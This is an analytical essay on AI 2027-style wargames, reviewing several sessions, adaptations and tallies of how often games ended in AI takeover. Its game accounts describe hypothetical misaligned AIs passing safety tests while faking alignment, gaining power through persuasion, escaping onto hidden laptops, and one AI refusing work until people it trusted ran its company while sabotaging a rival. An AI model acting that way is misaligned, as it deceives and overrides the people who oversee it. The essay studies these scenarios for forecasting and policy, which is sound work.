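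Giving the AI more players and more time to think would help a bit, though it would still be limited to human ideas. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested that an online audience could play the AI together, since a crowd can consider more options than the few humans opposing it. For a similar reason, Kokotajlo's old role-playing game let the AI's players stop the clock and confer.

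A facilitator can let the AI player state an aim without explaining how to achieve it. For example, the player says that the AI wants to win over the board of directors, and the facilitator decides whether it succeeds. However, the facilitator may give the AI abilities that real systems won't have, or won't have so soon.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which the players noticed a rogue AI and unplugged the world's servers, but by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers. The players decided the ending by largely agreeing that it would find a way to expand its power, possibly one they would never think of. They might be right, since an amateur playing chess against a world champion can predict the result without predicting a single move. But chess has fixed rules and a long record of champions beating amateurs. There is no such record for superintelligences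 hiding on a few computers, so the players' agreement mostly shows what they already believed about superintelligence.

This probably matters most for persuasion. A participant in the session with the power-seeking AI concluded that an AI could effectively take over through persuasion early in the game, before its persuasive skill was superhuman. Past a certain point, everyone with any power needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between the people they advise. Even an AI that follows its spec and accepts correction can become dangerous if the people it influences rewrite the spec to match its values. The same participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises.

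*AI 2027* weakly predicts, after debate within its team, that superhuman persuasion is possible. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that the most charismatic people are rare outliers, like the fastest sprinters. How far the best human stands out depends on how many humans there are, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best human also marked the limit of what's possible. This seems right, but it only shows that an AI could be more persuasive than any human. A facilitator still has to decide how persuasive an AI has become by a particular month, and whether it can persuade a president who has already heard that it might be misaligned.

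Alexander also thinks that the scenario wouldn't change much if superhuman persuasion were impossible. The exercise may be more sensitive to persuasion, since players of another AGI game found that when superhuman persuasiveness emerged had a big effect on how events unfolded. Persuasion and manipulation play a larger role in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, than in *AI 2027*.

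Weak plans make the AI less likely to win and generous rulings make it more likely, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. An AI player might overlook an easy route to power in one turn and talk a government into surrendering on a lucky roll in the next. Facilitators could at least measure the effect of persuasion by running several groups from the same starting state and goal draw, and capping the AI's persuasiveness at the level of the best human in half of the sessions. If the AIs won about as often with the cap, the doubts about persuasion would matter much less.

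## What players reported from five sessions

The fullest accounts by players cover five sessions. Two ran side by side in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, about four months before *AI 2027* came out. Adler's session, with a dozen people, came after publication. One player described the other two in 2026. In those, the organisers made one government far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than they expect it to be.

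Adler played the AI, so he knew its goals from the first dice roll. At The Curve, one of the two players who described their games ran the leading AI company, while the other represented its critics and had to guess at the AI's goals until the end. The player from 2026 hasn't revealed their role in the later session or who else took part, citing the Chatham House Rule, so the rule does cover some of these exercises.

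### A war that the AI won

In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes one of the two games at The Curve, which he had played the weekend before. The game began in early 2027 with an AI that could do an ordinary office worker's job, and by the end of that year AI was due to be more powerful than people. Other players played the President, Congress, OpenAI and the rest of the American AI companies, and Labenz played the companies' safety teams, the public and the press. China had much the same AI as America, possibly a stolen one, but stayed slightly behind throughout. The player representing the AI secretly rolled dice to determine how aligned the AI was, and the others could question him for clues.

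The AI player told Labenz that the AI had passed all of his safety teams' tests with no major red flags. But the transcripts contained unexpected behaviour, and the AI sometimes solved problems in ways the safety teams didn't understand. Labenz found this realistic. He decided that more testing wouldn't help, because an AI that was only pretending to be aligned would pass too, and he couldn't think of any result that would make him approve a dash to superintelligence on such a short schedule.

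He may well have been right, but his position gave the company less reason to listen to the safety teams. If they will object whatever the tests show, the company can't learn anything about this particular AI from their objection.

So Labenz turned to politics, demanding speed limits from OpenAI's player and threatening to go to Congress and the public, who knew little about the new AI because OpenAI hadn't released it. OpenAI's player refused, because China would get ahead. Labenz then had some of his safety staff leave and blow the whistle, while others stayed because they were fairly satisfied with the results. He thinks real safety teams would split much the same way, which would let a company answer any warning by pointing to the experts who had stayed.

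The warning achieved very little. Congress formed a committee that didn't do much. The public became alarmed, and Labenz, who was inventing its reactions as he went along, had people hold mass protests and then bomb data centres. This didn't slow the project either, and he thought it might just have made everything worse. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a leak is what leads to the Oversight Committee, which has the power to stop OpenBrain. The two committees differ in who set them up. The scenario's whistleblower gets the White House to act, while Labenz's only got Congress to act, and Congress had no seat in the meetings where the President and the company made their decisions. (This is one table's view of Congress, of course.)

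War began when the Chinese government saw that it was slightly behind and that an American superintelligence might soon leave it with no options. Labenz compared its position to Japan's after Japan lost its oil supply. China and the United States fought over Taiwan, ships sank, and the fighting disabled chip factories.

The players decided contested events like this one by each estimating how likely an outcome was, then rolling dice against the average. This reasonably addresses the worry that one facilitator would ask for a 6 where another would ask for a 9. If nine players say 50% and a tenth says 90%, the average rises only to 54%. But averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the players share.

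On average, the players put America's chance of winning the war at roughly 50%, even though they knew it had the better AI. That surprised Labenz, and it's a problem for a strategy he criticises in the same conversation, in which the US builds such a large lead in AI that China has to accept its terms. As Labenz says, nobody could tell whether the lead was decisive without fighting. A lead that both sides are unsure about may not deter anyone, and it gives the side that is behind a reason to fight before the gap grows.

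The AI player then offered to win the war if the President gave the AI control of the military. The President felt there was no choice and agreed. The AI did well enough that everyone could see it would win. China could still have used its nuclear weapons, but it accepted a face-saving peace. The AI player revealed the dice roll only after that. The AI had been mostly benevolent all along, so the humans got a happy ending.

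They had given the AI their armed forces without knowing its goals. If the AI player had drawn Adler's goals, which put the AI's own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, the war would probably have gone the same way, since an AI that wants to survive also gains from commanding an army. But that AI would probably have refused to give the army back when the President asked for it.

### The other game at The Curve

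The second group played outdoors. *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, an instalment of a weekly newsletter, describes the game from the perspective of OpenAI's player, who tried to do what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, would do. The player felt they had, if anything, been generous to Altman, since they took the alignment team's worries seriously and gave it basically what it insisted on. OpenAI tried to raise its concerns with the President, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Later, Altman lost a die roll in a struggle over the newly merged American AI project, and his player had to continue as Elon Musk. The person playing NATO and America's allies spent part of the game joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves.

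This game also ended well, which OpenAI's player attributes to the dice roll that gave the AI its goal, described as "true morality". The player considered this close to coherent extrapolated volition, a term in AI safety for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and the player presumes that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one. The player thinks ordinary alignment efforts are far more likely to produce a misaligned AI, and that the game would then have ended badly "one way or another".

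The player was most struck by how strongly events pulled everyone towards trusting the AI and hoping for the best. The AI only has to seem helpful and aligned, and hardly has to manipulate anyone, because each leader expects rivals to hand their decisions to an AI and win.

A leader acting alone has a strong reason to delegate to AI. If the AIs are aligned, a leader who holds back loses to a rival who delegates. If they are misaligned, the rival's AI takes over anyway, so holding back doesn't make anyone safer. This reasoning fails if the rival's AI is much weaker, or if one leader's refusal persuades the others to refuse too. Otherwise, only an agreement that covers everyone helps. Labenz's President had an even stronger reason to delegate because the country was already at war.

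Another lesson the player drew was not to waste good luck. An aligned AI doesn't guarantee a good ending, since China could still have started a nuclear war at Labenz's table. Avoiding a war between humans is a high priority if two thirds of AIs turn out aligned, but if only one in 20 does, most of the effort should go into alignment or halting development. A reader suggested that players who can no longer win should also try to lose less badly, for example by preventing an actively spiteful AI, although it may be impossible to tell which defeats are worse.

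OpenAI's player had also heard that a game once played by people with something like a national security background was "rather hopeful in key ways", and wanted to know if that would happen again. This account is secondhand and vague, but the answer would be useful because those players are closer to the people who would make the decisions.

### A worried America and a worried China

The two later games tested whether an agreement could stop the race. One resembled Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence. The American administration in this game was competent and very worried about AI takeover. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

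The other game was called "Optimal China". This time China was competent and worried, and it considered both AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The participant who played in both puts the difference down to leverage. America has more computing power and more influence over other countries. What each side could offer, and what it faced if talks failed, came out like this:

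| | Game resembling Plan A | "Optimal China" |
|---|---|---|
| Government seeking a pause | US, ahead in computing power | China, behind in computing power |
| What it could offer | A share of the future that China would otherwise probably lose | Almost nothing that a leading US wanted |
| What it faced without a deal | Probable victory in the race, with some risk of AI takeover | American dominance or AI takeover |
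| Result | Successful pause | AIs won |

In the game resembling Plan A, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US. In "Optimal China", China could be ahead on safety and devote all its resources to closing the gap in computing power, and still be stuck if the US and its leading company didn't care about takeover.

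Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US wins the race if there is no deal. If humans stay in control, the US then gets 90% of the future's value and China gets 10%. Both governments think that a race carries a 50% risk of takeover and that a pause would cut this to 10%. Racing is then worth 45% of the future's value to the US on average, so the US prefers a pause if the deal gives it a share of more than 50% when humans stay in control. China expects only 5% from a race, so it gains from any share above about 6%. Both would therefore accept a wide range of deals.

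If only China is worried, and the US thinks the risk is 5% with a race and 1% with a pause, racing is worth 85.5% of the future to the US, so it wants more than 86% in exchange for pausing. By China's own estimates, even the remaining 14% would be better than racing. But a deal that gives the US 86% of everything looks like American dominance, which this China also considers unacceptable. A China that feared only takeover could have conceded nearly everything to the US in return for slowing down. The role's two aims ruled out the concession most likely to work, so part of the result may come from how the organisers defined an "optimal" China.

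Kokotajlo, who commented on the game afterwards, agreed that China's position was rough but thought it could have been bolder. He would like to replay the game to see whether China can win by pushing harder for a deal early on. The game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, and each turn covers one to three months, so China gets three to nine moves. Its offers also lose value as the US gets closer to a victory that the US expects to be safe.

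Threats might have helped more than offers. Labenz's table thought each side had about an even chance of winning a war over Taiwan. Suppose the US and China in the example expect that too, and think the race will lead to a war whose winner takes the 90% share. Racing is then worth 47.5% of the future to the US, even though it isn't very worried about AI, so it would accept a pause for any share larger than that. China would accept one for any share above 28%, so a deal is possible again. These figures leave out the cost of the war, which should make both sides more willing to make a deal. But the threat only works if the US believes it, and a failed threat could lead to the same war as at Labenz's table.

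### What went wrong in "Optimal China"

In this game, the American companies' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because the environments for them are hard to build, and had no solution to suggest. To find out whether an AI would take power, a tester has to put it in a situation where it believes it can. A mock company or ministry would have to fool an AI that may soon be smarter than the people who built it. Persuasion is also hard to test because each piece of advice can be sound even if a year of advice leaves the AI in charge.

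Early persuasion worried the participant, who drew a practical lesson from it. An AI that follows its spec and is also very persuasive seems quite possible, so developers should perhaps err on the side of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and interpret it broadly enough to keep the AI from having undue influence on its users. "Undue" will be hard to define, though, because a president who always follows good advice looks, from outside, much like one who has lost control.

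Obedience caused a different problem when people inside an American AI company fought over who was in charge. The AI had reason to obey whoever wrote its system prompt, as long as neither faction asked for anything that violated principles such as human rights, so physical control of the computers became important. A faction with a shareholder vote or court order in its favor still couldn't direct the AI if it couldn't get into the building.

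In another session, the Trump administration had taken over the company, and the American AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. An AI like this can stop a bad faction from seizing a company, which an obedient one can't. But the humans then depend on the AI's judgement about who deserves power, and a misaligned AI could make exactly the same demand. The obedient AI leaves the outcome to whoever reaches the keyboard first, which isn't reassuring either. (In the outdoor game at The Curve, a die settled the equivalent struggle, so the AI's preferences apparently made no difference to it.)

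The war in "Optimal China" also made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important, because non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's output is 3% of the total. If missiles then destroy 60 units, the same output is 7.5% of what is left, so whoever receives Taiwan's chips can catch up more than twice as fast.

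The participant pointed out that this could happen without any missiles. If someone invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, existing data centres would lose much of their importance and new production would matter more. One reader thought Taiwan was likely to be taken, and that forecasts didn't account for this enough unless AI progress turned out to be extremely fast.

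At Labenz's table, the war damaged the chip factories instead, which should have had nearly the opposite effect. When few new chips are arriving, the country that already has more data centres tends to keep its lead. If China wrecked Taiwan's factories, it would stop America from pulling further ahead in chips, but it wouldn't catch up. Labenz told The Cognitive Revolution that his group mostly dealt with the disruption by assuming that such capable AIs would work out how to build new factories quickly. That may be true of a superintelligence, but the assumption removed one of the war's main harms just when the players were deciding whether the outcome was good.

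### How far the two games can be compared

The organisers changed which government was worried between the 2026 games, and the result was the opposite, but that change may not be the reason. Other things changed unintentionally. The AI player drew new goals, at least some of the players were probably different, and anyone who played twice had learned something from the first game. Each version was also run only once. If the humans had an even chance in every game regardless of the governments, a pair of sessions would still come out this way one time in four.

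The two games at The Curve conference give some idea of how much sessions can differ without anyone planning it. They apparently started from the same premise, but with different players and separate goal draws. In one, the US and China fought a war and the President gave the AI control of the military. In the other, the players merged the American AI projects and agreed on a weak pause. Both games ended well for the humans, but only because both AIs turned out to be benevolent.

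The participant's explanation is better evidence than the results, because the imbalance in computing power is real and the argument about what each side gains from a deal doesn't depend on a particular dice roll. The one-sided results in both games are also weak evidence, since close results would be easier to blame on luck. But players can usually find a reason for an outcome once they know it. If the game resembling Plan A happened to have an aligned AI, the humans might have won without a pause.

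The two games also don't show what happens when both governments are worried, or when neither is. Without a session in which neither is worried, we can't tell whether China's efforts in "Optimal China" helped. They may have delayed the AIs' victory, or brought it closer by adding to the conflict between humans. A session with two worried governments would test whether American leverage is needed or only makes up for the other government's lack of concern. And since the organisers assigned worry and competence to a government, winning more games wouldn't make it more likely that a real administration would have them.

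More runs would reduce the role of luck. Smith and colleagues used the same crisis in all four of their sessions at RAND, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who studied *Intelligence Rising*, drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games. The AI Futures Project could learn something from far fewer than 43. Suppose it ran three sessions with a worried America and three with a worried China, and the humans won all three with America and lost all three with China. There are 20 ways to distribute three wins among six sessions, so if the choice of government made no difference, the wins would fall in this pattern 5% of the time. The six sessions would take about 24 hours of play, preferably with the same facilitator and the same secret goal draw in every session, and with new players each time so that nobody already knew the AI's goals.

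## Sessions run and adapted by others

Outside the AI Futures Project, some hosts have run the exercise largely unchanged, while others have rewritten it for a different subject or borrowed its setting for another kind of game. Only Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, has published an account of what its players did. The hosts in Munich and Montréal published invitations, and Contrary Research published rules. These show what the hosts planned, but the sessions may have gone quite differently.

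### A wargame about animals

Sentient Futures wanted to know whether animal advocates' strategies would still work if AI advanced quickly and the great powers came close to war. It first ran the original exercise once to learn the mechanics. Then it wrote a scenario about animal welfare and tried it at the Compassionate Futures Summit. It revised the game further and ran it in Warsaw in September 2025, just before CARE, an animal-rights conference.

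Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. The organisers chose people who might influence the movement's direction, and matched roles to what each person knew. Besides governments, AI companies and the media, the roles included meat producers, alternative protein makers, advocates and funders. With equal turns to address the room, each player would have had nine and a half minutes, compared with 17 to 30 minutes in a four-hour session of the original with eight to 14 players.

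The game's scenario began in January 2029, under a Vance administration. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. They don't list the AIs among the roles, or mention a goal draw or a misaligned AI. Leaving these out gave the players more time for food and farming, but meant they couldn't learn about an AI that deceives its makers.

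In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Alternative proteins became more common in most other places because governments, worried about war and food prices, came to treat them as strategic infrastructure. China's cheap chicken also did well. When the EU blocked it, China offered a cage-free version. Advocates campaigned hard against Golden Wing in Africa, but consumers there cared more about price and availability.

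Most of the animal advocates' usual tactics failed in the exercise. An undercover investigation in China achieved nothing, and public pressure had no time to build. After lobbying by meat producers, the US government revoked or froze the nonprofit status of some groups. One donor tried to assassinate the President. But AI company employees who sympathised with animals became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

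Vegan employees at one AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until AGI arrived, when the company no longer needed them and the government ordered it to fire them. The episode is more convincing than most because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, regardless of who is president or what the players roll. The ban on cultivated meat is weaker evidence, although the organisers concluded that it had a "devastating lock-in effect". It came from one government's choice in the first round, and a different president might have subsidised cultivated meat to compete with China.

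One participant said, "The game made me sad." Another thought the players representing animal organisations had been badly underprepared, and suggested using such games to test strategies once the movement has developed some. A third saw room to work with farming-technology companies on reducing suffering, but found it deeply unsatisfying to rely on that alone.

The organisers mainly regret that the race between the US and China took up so much of the game. A pause on AI development soon collapsed, and by the last turn a world war looked close. The same thing had happened in the earlier animal version, where animals were sidelined. Several teams also confused specialised AI tools with AGI, for example by trying to target campaigns with protein-modelling software. The organisers call their starting forecast amateurish and say they simplified a lot to keep the game moving.

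If the organizers ran the game again, they would require more of the players' actions to be about animals. This would produce more discussion of animals, but it could also hide how governments would behave. If governments on the brink of war would ignore chickens, a player who ignores them is playing the role well. Starting the scenario a year or two earlier might work better, since advocates would have time to campaign before the crisis took up the players' attention.

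### Munich, Montréal and a company retreat

The other adaptations kept the focus on AI but changed the pace and the cast:

| Game | Opens | Length of a turn | Game time per turn | Who plays the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | January 2029 | Up to 45 minutes | Not published | No role listed |
| Munich, second session | May 2027 | 10 minutes | One month | Players, as "o5" and a network of AI agents |
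| Montréal | January 2028 | About 30 minutes | One to three months | One or more players |
| Contrary retreat | Mid-2026 | 6.5 minutes | Four to six months | Nobody; a language model narrates |

The Munich sessions stayed close to the original story. Parzival advertised the opening session as the first in Europe. The registration site lists 16 attendees for it and 26 for the second. The roles advertised for the first session included the US National Security Agency and the Saudi crown prince, but no AI. For the second, Parzival added "o5", presumably a future OpenAI model, and the agent network. Both lists of roles ended in "etc.", so someone may have played an AI in the first session too.

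In Munich, three ten-minute turns cover three months, which one half-hour turn in Montréal can also cover, so Munich's game clock isn't necessarily faster. But Munich's players have to stop negotiating three times in that half-hour to hear what happened. This gives them more chances to react to events but less time to work out a deal, especially a complicated one like a treaty with inspections. Montréal's facilitator can also slow the game clock for important decisions. Starting from the beginning of May 2027, Munich's players would take 50 minutes to reach October, when the scenario's committee decides what to do about Agent-4. Montréal's players would take two and a half hours if each half-hour turn covered one month.

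Large groups make short turns harder. Fourteen players can form 91 pairs for private conversations, and 26 can form 325. If a single facilitator spent 30 seconds ruling on each of 26 players' actions, it would take 13 minutes, longer than the turn. Players could share roles, or the host could recruit assistants.

The Munich cast also includes more companies. Parzival offered roles for the heads of OpenAI and xAI, as well as for SSI and China's DeepSeek, so a chief executive who considers slowing down has to worry about American rivals as well as China. If each company independently had an 80% chance of keeping to a pause, a pause between two companies would hold 64% of the time, but a pause among four would hold only 41% of the time. A cast like this also tests, at least in a small way, Kokotajlo's view that the smaller companies won't matter much.

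Montréal's session is the closest to the original. The hosts credit the AI Futures Project with building the exercise, and they kept the main roles, the dice and the instruction to act realistically. They scheduled it for four hours on the afternoon of 26 July 2026. The community's event listing shows three attendees, but more people may have attended, since the hosts described it as a session for confirmed participants. If only three people came, each would have had to play about two of the six roles, and anyone playing both the company's management and its safety team couldn't have kept information secret between them.

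Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, designed for a retreat, takes little more than its setting from *AI 2027*. Five teams play the US, China, a leading AI company, a rival modelled on Anthropic, and a coalition of the EU, Britain and their allies. The coalition has no leading AI company, but its goal is to keep any one actor from dominating and to establish enforceable rules for AI. This should give the Europeans more to do than they had in *The Endgame*. Each team also has four secret scores and a hidden objective, which the game master reveals only at the end.

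The timed parts of its six rounds total 39 minutes and cover the two years from mid-2026 to mid-2028, which is about a minute and a half of play for each month of game time. (The rules say that each round lasts about six months, which would make three years.) Teams submit their orders simultaneously and in secret, so a government can agree to a treaty in the open discussion and break it in the same round before anyone can respond. In the original, players talk through their actions, which gives the others more warning.

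A language model acts as game master. It works out the results of all five teams' actions together, writes the next crisis and updates the scores. In practice, outcomes depend on the model's assessment of the teams' plans, although Contrary Research says that the game involves no dice or luck and that outcomes depend on how well the teams plan, negotiate and anticipate one another. In the game's background, a misaligned AI is discovered in late 2027. No player controls it, so the players can't question it face to face or watch someone decide whether to betray them.

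### The online version

The online exercise that the AI Futures Project planned in 2025 was more ambitious. With language models playing the other characters, nobody would need to facilitate. The group expected the result to look and feel very different from a session around a table while teaching much the same things. One reader urged it to allow for any mix of people and models from the start, because a game designed for one player is hard to convert later. (Several others wanted to talk about the music.)

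There is no public sign that the AI Futures Project has built the online game. Its blog posts from December 2025 to early October 2026 don't announce one, and its current staff page doesn't mention one. The group now tells donors that it is developing exercises for decision-makers, a much smaller audience than the millions it had in mind in 2025. It may still be working on the online game privately, or it may have decided that other work mattered more.

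Other people have built simpler games of this kind. *Rehearsing the Future* presents a free exercise made by a group that met in India in the summer of 2025. One person plays a role in an election misinformation crisis, while a language model runs the story and plays the other characters. The developers aren't sure that a single-player game can capture what makes these exercises powerful, or that it's responsible to let AI score it. They suggest combining digital tools with in-person sessions.

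Sentinel's tool, called grim, runs in the messaging app Telegram. According to *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, a language model proposes several possible outcomes of a player's action and gives each a weight. The program picks one at random according to the weights, and another model works it into the story. This seems better than Contrary's approach for learning about the future, because anyone who thinks the attack on the data centre had a 30% chance of working rather than 70% can point to the number and change it. The developers hope that AI will let groups run five to 100 times as many serious wargames.

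A hundred games with the same model aren't a hundred independent opinions, though. If the model predicts in one game that China would never accept inspections, it will probably predict the same in most of the others. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews the use of language models in wargames where players describe their moves in ordinary words, and reports that early tests found brittle reasoning, invented facts and broken rules. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer raises a different doubt, which better reasoning might not remove. The game is meant to show what less-than-rational people do under the influence of incentives and emotions, and the designer isn't convinced that 50 AI agents could stand in for them.

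### Reaching more players

A good facilitator who ran a full table of 14 every day would need 196 years to reach a million players. An online game could reach that many in a month, but a player who tried something clever would get a ruling from an AI model instead of from someone who has spent years thinking about the problem and can explain the ruling afterwards.

Shorter games are another way to reach more people. *Intelligence Rising* usually takes about four to five hours, but Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) mentions an abbreviated version. It's unclear how much less players learn from a shorter game. The player who had tried both an AI Futures wargame and *The Endgame*, which lasted an hour and a half, thought they had learned about as much from each. That's only one person, and people probably learn less from their second game than from their first. Still, a short game might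 be good enough for people who will never get to play a long one.

The AI Futures Project could also reach more people by publishing its rules. Hosts have to ask it for the exercise, and at least three readers, including one who wanted to play in Munich, have publicly asked for the rules or a description of how the game works. Sentient Futures has already put its own materials online. Strangers would run some bad sessions with published rules, but they are already running sessions without them. A list of past rulings, with the reasons for each, would give new facilitators some of the authors' experience.

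The Warsaw game is decent evidence that the format can work without its authors in charge, since the players produced a detailed story and some of them left with new ideas about strategy. The test wasn't fully independent, because the AI Futures Project gave early guidance and the organisers thank Lifland and Jonas Vollmer, who had helped run the original exercises, for helping with the game. Munich might be a better test, but nobody has published an account of how play went there.

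None of these games can show whether the forecasts are right. In Warsaw, for example, the organisers told the players that AGI arrives around 2029. A game about a past crisis is easier to check, since a host can run it several times and compare the results with what happened. The first such check for *AI 2027* is months away. By the end of April 2027, it should be clearer whether an American company has a superhuman coder, though it may take much longer to find out whether China has stolen it.

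## How often play ended in loss of control

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a count of how its games ended. It says on its About page that most games finish with superintelligence, and that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, but it doesn't say how often the AIs won. In some games, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few escalate to a third world war. Parzival copied this description into an invitation for Munich in June 2025, so it can only cover earlier games.

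Kokotajlo gave a much fuller account in a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. By then the group had run about 100 games, roughly three times the number on its About page. Most were standard games, which open a few months before AI takes over the work of AI research. Their start dates now range from 2027 to 2030. About ten were Plan A games, in which the organisers tell the players that the US and China have already agreed to some sort of deal and must now work out the details.

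Kokotajlo was speaking from memory, with phrases like "roughly twice", and he had rough figures for only a few outcomes:

| Event | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the end | Most games | AI Futures Project |
| World war | A few games | AI Futures Project |
| Late US-China agreement to shut AI down | Many games, but not most | 80,000 Hours |
| Takeover when the AIs are misaligned | "Often" | 80,000 Hours |
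| Rogue AI still in hiding when time runs out | Three or four games | 80,000 Hours |
| Takeover in Plan A games | About two of ten | 80,000 Hours |
| US President becomes dictator | At least one game | 80,000 Hours |

The most important figure here is also the vaguest. "Often" could mean half or nine tenths of the games with misaligned AIs, and Kokotajlo didn't say how many games had misaligned AIs.

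### Endings that look like loss of control

In an ending with loss of control, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and humans can't take it back. Several other endings are easy to confuse with this one.

In the game that produced a dictator, the AIs were successfully aligned. The President used them to take over the United States, then agreed with Xi Jinping to split the world between the two of them. Europe and many Americans tried to stop this, apparently without much success. Nearly everyone on Earth lost control of their future to these two men, and better alignment research wouldn't have helped.

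Endings like this may once have been common. Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov interviewed Kokotajlo for the Win-Win Podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), released the same day as *AI 2027*. In the episode description, they promised to explain why "so many of them end with one person taking over the world". A podcast description is weak evidence about frequency, but this one shows why "takeover" is a poor label for a tally, since some of the takeovers are by people.

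War can occur in a game with any ending, so a tally should record it separately. At Labenz's table, for example, the game ended well for the humans despite a war over Taiwan.

Some games run out of time before it is clear who will win. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a situation that had come up three or four times by the last turn. A rogue AI is moving between collections of laptops while the police hunt for it. Its escape has frightened governments into shutting down most of the world's data centres, and an international consortium is working out how to rebuild AI slowly and safely. Meanwhile the US or China, or both, are secretly pressing ahead with a small stock of smuggled chips. The rogue AI is the smartest mind on the planet, but it has hardly any computing power for research and needs human allies, whom it must protect from the authorities. The consortium has nearly all the chips,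 but may fall apart or make a mistake. Kokotajlo thinks the AI is more likely to win, though he considers the outcome far from settled. It would be misleading to count these games as takeovers, or as human victories because of the shutdown.

Other takeovers probably go unnoticed too, because the game ends before they become apparent. A game gets through six or seven turns and covers about a year, so one that starts in April 2027 stops around April 2028. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't kill anyone until 2030. A group that played out exactly that story would stop while the AI was still a trusted adviser to the government, and the players might go home thinking they had won unless someone asked the AI player what would have happened next.

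### Why a count would partly measure the dice

Even if every game had a clear ending, the share of takeovers would depend on the goal draw. Let *m* be the chance that the AI is misaligned. Let *a* be the chance of a takeover when it's misaligned, and *b* the chance of a takeover when it isn't. Then

share of takeovers = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

The last of these chances isn't zero, because an aligned AI can build a misaligned successor. In one game, AIs at several companies told everyone they could that they didn't think they could align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster.

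Suppose *m* is 0.7, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.05, all invented numbers. The share of takeovers is then 0.56 + 0.015, or 57.5%. If the organisers change the dice so that *m* is 0.4, and everyone plays the same way, the share drops to 0.32 + 0.03, or 35%. AIs would seem to usually beat humans in the first set of games and usually lose in the second, though the only difference is a number the organisers chose before play began.

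Dice may not determine *m* in every game. Players have described dice rolls, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the person playing the AIs "decided" whether they were aligned, which may just be shorthand for reading the dice. If some people playing the AIs do choose, then *m* reflects their opinions about alignment or their taste for drama. A player who chose late could more or less choose the ending, because once the humans have put the AIs in charge of everything, announcing that the AIs are misaligned is nearly the same as announcing a takeover.

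Kokotajlo also said that some AI players decided the AIs would be aligned only if the humans had taken certain steps to align them. This is more realistic than a single roll at the start, since safety work ought to make some difference. But *m* then depends partly on how well the humans play, so the dice alone don't determine it.

A count restricted to games with misaligned AIs would be more useful, because it would estimate *a*, which people could combine with their own views about alignment. Someone who kept the invented *a* and *b* but thought that only one AI in ten would be misaligned would get 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5%. But *a* also depends on the misaligned AIs' goals. An AI that exploits flaws in its scoring is probably less likely to seize power than one whose goal is power. And misaligned AIs that can't align their successors to themselves may stall, as Kokotajlo recalls happening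 in one game.

Kokotajlo says that by the end of a standard game, the AIs could usually take over easily if they were misaligned, because the humans have let them improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more in order to beat other humans. This observation depends much less on the dice roll, since people in human roles make these decisions without knowing the AIs' goals and would probably make many of the same ones whatever the result. It may be the most informative thing he has said about the endings. It still relies on somebody's judgement of what a superintelligence could do, and a sceptical facilitator might judge from the same final turn that the humans could recover.

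### What a few dozen games can show

Luck also matters a good deal. Suppose AIs took over in 15 of 25 hypothetical games, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with such a count, would be about 41% to 77%. The AIs might be slightly more likely to lose than to win, or they might win three times out of four. Even with 60 takeovers in 100 games, the range would be about 50% to 69%.

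The calculation assumes that the games are independent and all have the same odds of ending in loss of control. But they share facilitators, a forecast and some players, so the 25 games provide less information than 25 independent games would. If they provided only as much information as ten independent games, the range would widen to about 31% to 83%.

The Plan A games come closest to giving a real rate of takeover. If exactly two of ten games ended in takeover, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 51%. That range includes Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under a real Plan A, but it also includes 10% and 45%.

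He also says that the Plan A games have gone much better on average than the standard ones. Luck could explain this, depending on the takeover rate in standard games, which nobody has published. If 60% of standard games end in takeover, ten games with the same odds would produce two or fewer takeovers only about 1% of the time, so the Plan A premise would almost certainly be making a difference. If the standard rate is 40%, that result would occur about 17% of the time, and luck would be a fairly plausible explanation.

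In one of the failed Plan A games, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent, and kept tightening the limit. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't help much with safety research, so several years of delay produced little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, the companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Someone designing a real pause could guard against this kind of failure without knowing whether it happens in 5% or 50% of games.

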